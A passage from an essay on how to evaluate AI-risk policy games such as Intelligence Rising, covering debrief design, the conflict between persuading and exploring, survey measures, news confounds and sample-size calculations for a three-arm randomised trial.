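Before play, organisers can hand out a page listing the assumptions that most affect the ending, such as the pace of AI progress and the odds that the AI turns out hostile. They can put their own best estimate beside each one, along with the estimate of a well-informed person who disagrees. This takes little effort, but it may not do much, since Green and Brock's readers believed a story about as much when they knew it was fiction as when they didn't.

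Players may be more likely to treat a premise as an assumption if they can change it. The climate simulators C-ROADS and En-ROADS let users do this. In *Designing for impact*, Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026) describe public documentation and about 250 adjustable settings, which let users check whether a result holds under different assumptions. They suggest that this openness improves learning, but only as a hypothesis for future research. An AI game can't offer a tested model, but its facilitator could replay the last turn with one premise changed.

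With 24 players, an organiser could also run the same opening crisis in two rooms. AI progress might continue at full speed in one and stall in the other. When the two groups compare results afterwards, they should have more confidence in a policy that helped in both rooms than in one that helped in only one. Imagining several futures made Tetlock's experts think all of them more likely. To guard against this, players could first estimate the probability of each outcome separately, then see their total and correct it to 100%.

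Evidence from climate games suggests that players stay more hopeful when their choices can avert the disaster. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in the AI game Intelligence Rising, cooperation between states, or a pause before building the most advanced systems, often prevented catastrophe, though they say such caution may be less realistic. Some climate facilitators keep accepting new offers until the players succeed, but doing this in an AI game would imply that somebody knows how to make AI safe. It is more honest to set the odds before play and let a second attempt fail on a bad roll.

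Kapmeier and colleagues also describe asking participants what they expect before each run of the simulator. In an AI game, players could write down how likely they think a move is to succeed before the facilitator rules on it. If nearly everyone expected a shutdown to work and the facilitator said it failed, the group should examine that ruling in the debrief.

### What a debrief can and cannot do

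Simulations can teach skills very well. Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues combined 145 studies in higher education and found an average effect size of 0.85 on complex skills. Extra guidance for learners also helped. But a player can't check a newly formed opinion about AI takeover the way a student can usually check whether they performed a skill correctly.

Evidence on the debrief itself is less consistent. *Debriefing in Simulation Games* (Feinberg, 2003) describes an experiment in which 238 American high school students played an economics game. They were randomly assigned to discuss it aloud, answer written questions, do both or have no debrief. The debriefs seemed to help slightly on a test straight afterwards, but most differences were small and not statistically significant. With about 60 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

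*Teaching the dynamics of the growth of a business venture* (Capelo, Pereira and Dias, 2021) tested whether it helps to show players the model behind a game. Two classes in Lisbon, 45 students in total, ran an imaginary energy company three times. One class saw only the results of its decisions. The other also saw diagrams of what affected what in the model. After the first run, an instructor spent 40 minutes explaining the diagrams to that class. After the second run, the instructor led an hour's discussion of how the model, the students' decisions and the company's performance were connected. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

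| Run | What the second class had received | Performance, first class | Performance, second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Diagrams | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Second | Diagrams and explanation | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Third | Diagrams, explanation and discussion | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The diagrams alone made no difference. Scores for understanding followed a similar pattern, with a clear gap only in the third run (0.28 against 0.46). A later study, *Expanding model transparency and learning potential through structural and behavioural debriefings* (Capelo, Pereira and Dias, 2025), again found that a visible model improved students' performance when they also received an explanation of it, and improved their understanding when they had the discussion as well. Only three of the study's six hypotheses were supported.

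The 2021 result is less impressive than it looks in the table. The second class received 100 minutes of teaching that the first did not, and one of the researchers taught both classes. The researchers also inferred understanding from students' decisions in the same game, so a student who followed the instructor's advice without understanding it would have scored well.

If an hour with an expert makes people much better at playing by a simulator's rules, a similar session could also make players of an AI game more convinced that its rules are true. A good debrief therefore has to do more than explain the rules. Feinberg argues that students can also use it to question the model underneath a game.

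A facilitator might begin by revealing the secret moves, the dice and the odds, then ask which rule most affected the ending. Each player could then write down another way the same events might have ended, which is close to the task that reduced bias in Hirt and Markman's experiments. Next, the group could list what the rules left out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, admit that their game followed big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft while start-ups were building many of the best products. Finally, a guest who doubts the scenario could argue against it for ten minutes, and only then should players give their second set of probabilities.

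### Exploring futures or persuading players

Intelligence Rising was meant to explore futures and raise awareness of risk, but these aims conflicted when its designers chose the pace of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they set a pace faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also chose a short timeline because it kept world politics familiar.

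Real progress then came closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected, so players who believed the game were better informed about speed. But the designers had chosen that pace for reasons other than its likelihood, and the same technique would have misled players if progress had stalled.

The two aims also conflict during play. Suppose a player finds an easy way to contain the AI in the second turn. A facilitator who wants to explore will let the plan work if it seems sound, and the session may end early with a good outcome. A facilitator who wants players to leave worried has a reason to find a flaw in it. Organisers can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as containment, and by recording every plan the facilitator blocks and why.

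In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) asked 40 members of the public how an interactive tool should present the risks of facial recognition. Twenty-two liked a narrative design best, but participants worried that it could restrict what users explored and bias them by dwelling on risks or on benefits.

Persuasion is legitimate if the organisers are open about it, as health agencies are when they try to persuade people to stop smoking. An official playing a campaigner's game can allow for the campaigner's aims, but not if the invitation describes the game as neutral foresight. Before play, organisers should say who is paying, what they hope players will believe or do, and which premises they have exaggerated. Funding matters because the clients vary. Some of the 43 Intelligence Rising games were paid workshops, and four were for AI companies. Organisers should also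 publish how earlier sessions ended, along with the odds they had set, so that nobody mistakes a count of endings for a forecast.

### A trial with three groups

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, but they describe this as an impression. A randomised experiment could test it. Everyone would agree in advance to attend whichever event they were given, answer the first survey, and then be assigned by lot to one of three groups:

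- The first group plays the AI game and has the debrief.
- The second group attends a briefing on the same scenario, with the same premises, length and facilitators. It hears how earlier sessions unfolded, with roughly the same mix of endings as the first group experiences.
- The third group plays a placebo game of the same length, perhaps about planning a city's tram network.

Comparing the first and third groups measures the effect of the whole AI session, and comparing the first and second measures what playing adds to hearing the same story. The placebo game should avoid races and treaties, since these could change players' views about cooperation, as Monopoly may have changed views about inequality in the Spent experiments.

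The players' backgrounds matter as much as the number of players. In at least 25 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, most players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A trial with similar people would reveal little about officials who are new to the subject, so organisers should recruit enough newcomers to report the newcomers' results separately.

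The survey has to measure risk perception, causal models and policy preferences separately, along with fatalism and accuracy.

| What might change | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Risk perception | How likely is an AI takeover by 2050? How likely are several rival outcomes? |
| Causal model | How might a takeover happen, and which steps could people interrupt? |
| Policy preference | Which of these measures would you support at the stated cost, and which comes first? |
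| Fatalism | Can anyone do anything about it? How likely is a takeover with an enforced treaty, and without one? |
| Accuracy | Which of these events will happen within six months? Which of these incident reports are real? |

A test of an AI game should ask separately how likely players think catastrophe is and how high a priority they give AI, because a game could raise their estimates of the danger without changing their priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

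The two treaty estimates help detect fatalism, but someone who gives the same answer to both may only think this particular treaty is a bad idea. The survey therefore also needs the direct question of whether anyone can do anything.

For the forecasts, researchers can square the gap between a player's probability and what happened. A player who gives 70% to an event that happens scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09,

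and one who gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen scores

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The list of events to forecast should include many unrelated ones, some that a worried person would expect and some that a relaxed person would. Otherwise one large AI accident could make the more alarmed group seem better at forecasting on every question. Mixing real incident reports with invented ones similarly distinguishes accuracy from suspicion. People who don't know which group a player was in should grade the written answers about causes.

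All organisers should use identically worded questionnaires, including the answer options. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys in which many people took a middle answer when one was available, including 37% in a recent Pew survey. If one organiser offered a middle option and another didn't, their games could appear to have different effects when only the questionnaires differed.

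### News between the surveys

The trial should survey everyone again after about four months to see which changes last. By then, AI news will have changed some people's minds, whether or not they played. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. If an organiser had surveyed 100 typical Americans before a game in 2025 and again a year later, about eight more would have held that view in the second survey, even if the game had no effect.

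Organisers can't simply subtract the national trend, because it depends on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who feel more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until 2026. The trend also depends on the players' politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. A class of liberal students would therefore need a different correction from a class of conservative ones. Even a short gap between surveys isn't entirely safe, since YouGov (2025) found that the same concern had grown within months.

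Randomly assigned comparison groups remove the need for such corrections, because they see the same headlines as the players and have, on average, the same politics. This works only if all three kinds of session take place in the same weeks. If the placebo games all happened in March and the AI games in May, a serious accident in April would affect the placebo group's second surveys and the AI group's first surveys.

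A comparison group can't correct for drop-out if different kinds of people leave each group. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. If Republicans who disliked the AI game ignored the follow-up, the remaining players would look more worried than the comparison groups even if nobody had changed their mind.

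Follow-up surveys can still get high response rates. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March and reached 93% of them again in June and July. At the Harvard talk, 129 people took the first survey, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 of them to a second one that same evening. A trial should collect contact details at the start and pay people for answering the last survey.

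### How many players it would take

Evaluations of exercises are often far too small to detect an effect of realistic size. *AgentBnB* (2025) reports a test in which four volunteers played a browser-based cybersecurity exercise and answered a questionnaire straight afterwards.

A reasonable target for an AI game is 0.24 standard deviations, the average effect of narrative video games on attitudes. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Those two choices give the figure 2.8 in the standard formula for comparing two groups:

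people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.24² ≈ 272.

The formula assumes that each person's answers are independent of everyone else's. In a session of 12, they aren't. One eloquent player may persuade the whole table, and all 12 see the same ending. The intra-session correlation measures this as the share of the variation in answers that lies between sessions instead of between people in the same session. If it is 0.05, the trial needs more people by a factor of

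1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55.

That makes 272 × 1.55 ≈ 422 people per group, or 36 sessions. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI games, and a dramatic ending could raise it. The benefit of playing over a good briefing could also be much less than 0.24.

| Effect | Intra-session correlation | People per group | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 272 | 23 |
| 0.24 | 0.05 | 422 | 36 |
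| 0.24 | 0.10 | 572 | 48 |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 1,688 | 141 |

A trial with 36 sessions per group could therefore show whether an AI game changes people about as much as other games do, but it would probably miss a small advantage over the briefing. Researchers can run fewer sessions if they use the first survey to adjust for what each person believed at the start. If people's first and last answers correlate at 0.7 and the session itself adds as much shared variation as before, about 25 sessions per group would be enough. Without that adjustment, losing a fifth of the answers to drop-out would raise the requirement from 36 sessions per group to 41.

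The trial needs 36 AI games, 36 briefings and 36 placebo games. Intelligence Rising was played 43 times in almost four years, and at that rate the AI games alone would take more than three years. By the end of the trial, AI systems would have changed so much that the first and last players would be discussing very different technology.

Several organisers could run the study together in a year. If six took part, each would run 18 sessions, six of each of the three kinds. They would share the questionnaire, the placebo game and an analysis plan published in advance, and someone who had designed none of the games would analyse the data. Each organiser would randomly assign its own participants to the three groups, so that a difference between RAND's guests and a university's students wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the game.

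If the organisers use different games, the pooled average could hide that one game informed its players while another misled them. Each organiser's own result would come from 72 people per group and be uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so only large differences between games would show up. Using a single game would give a clearer answer, but only about that game.

An organiser working alone can test parts of a game by randomising players within each session. For example, half the players could spend ten minutes writing about how the crisis might have ended differently, while the other half summarise what happened. Both halves hear the same speeches and see the same ending, so differences between sessions cancel out. Detecting an effect of 0.24 would take about 544 players, or 46 sessions of 12, only slightly more than Intelligence Rising has already logged.
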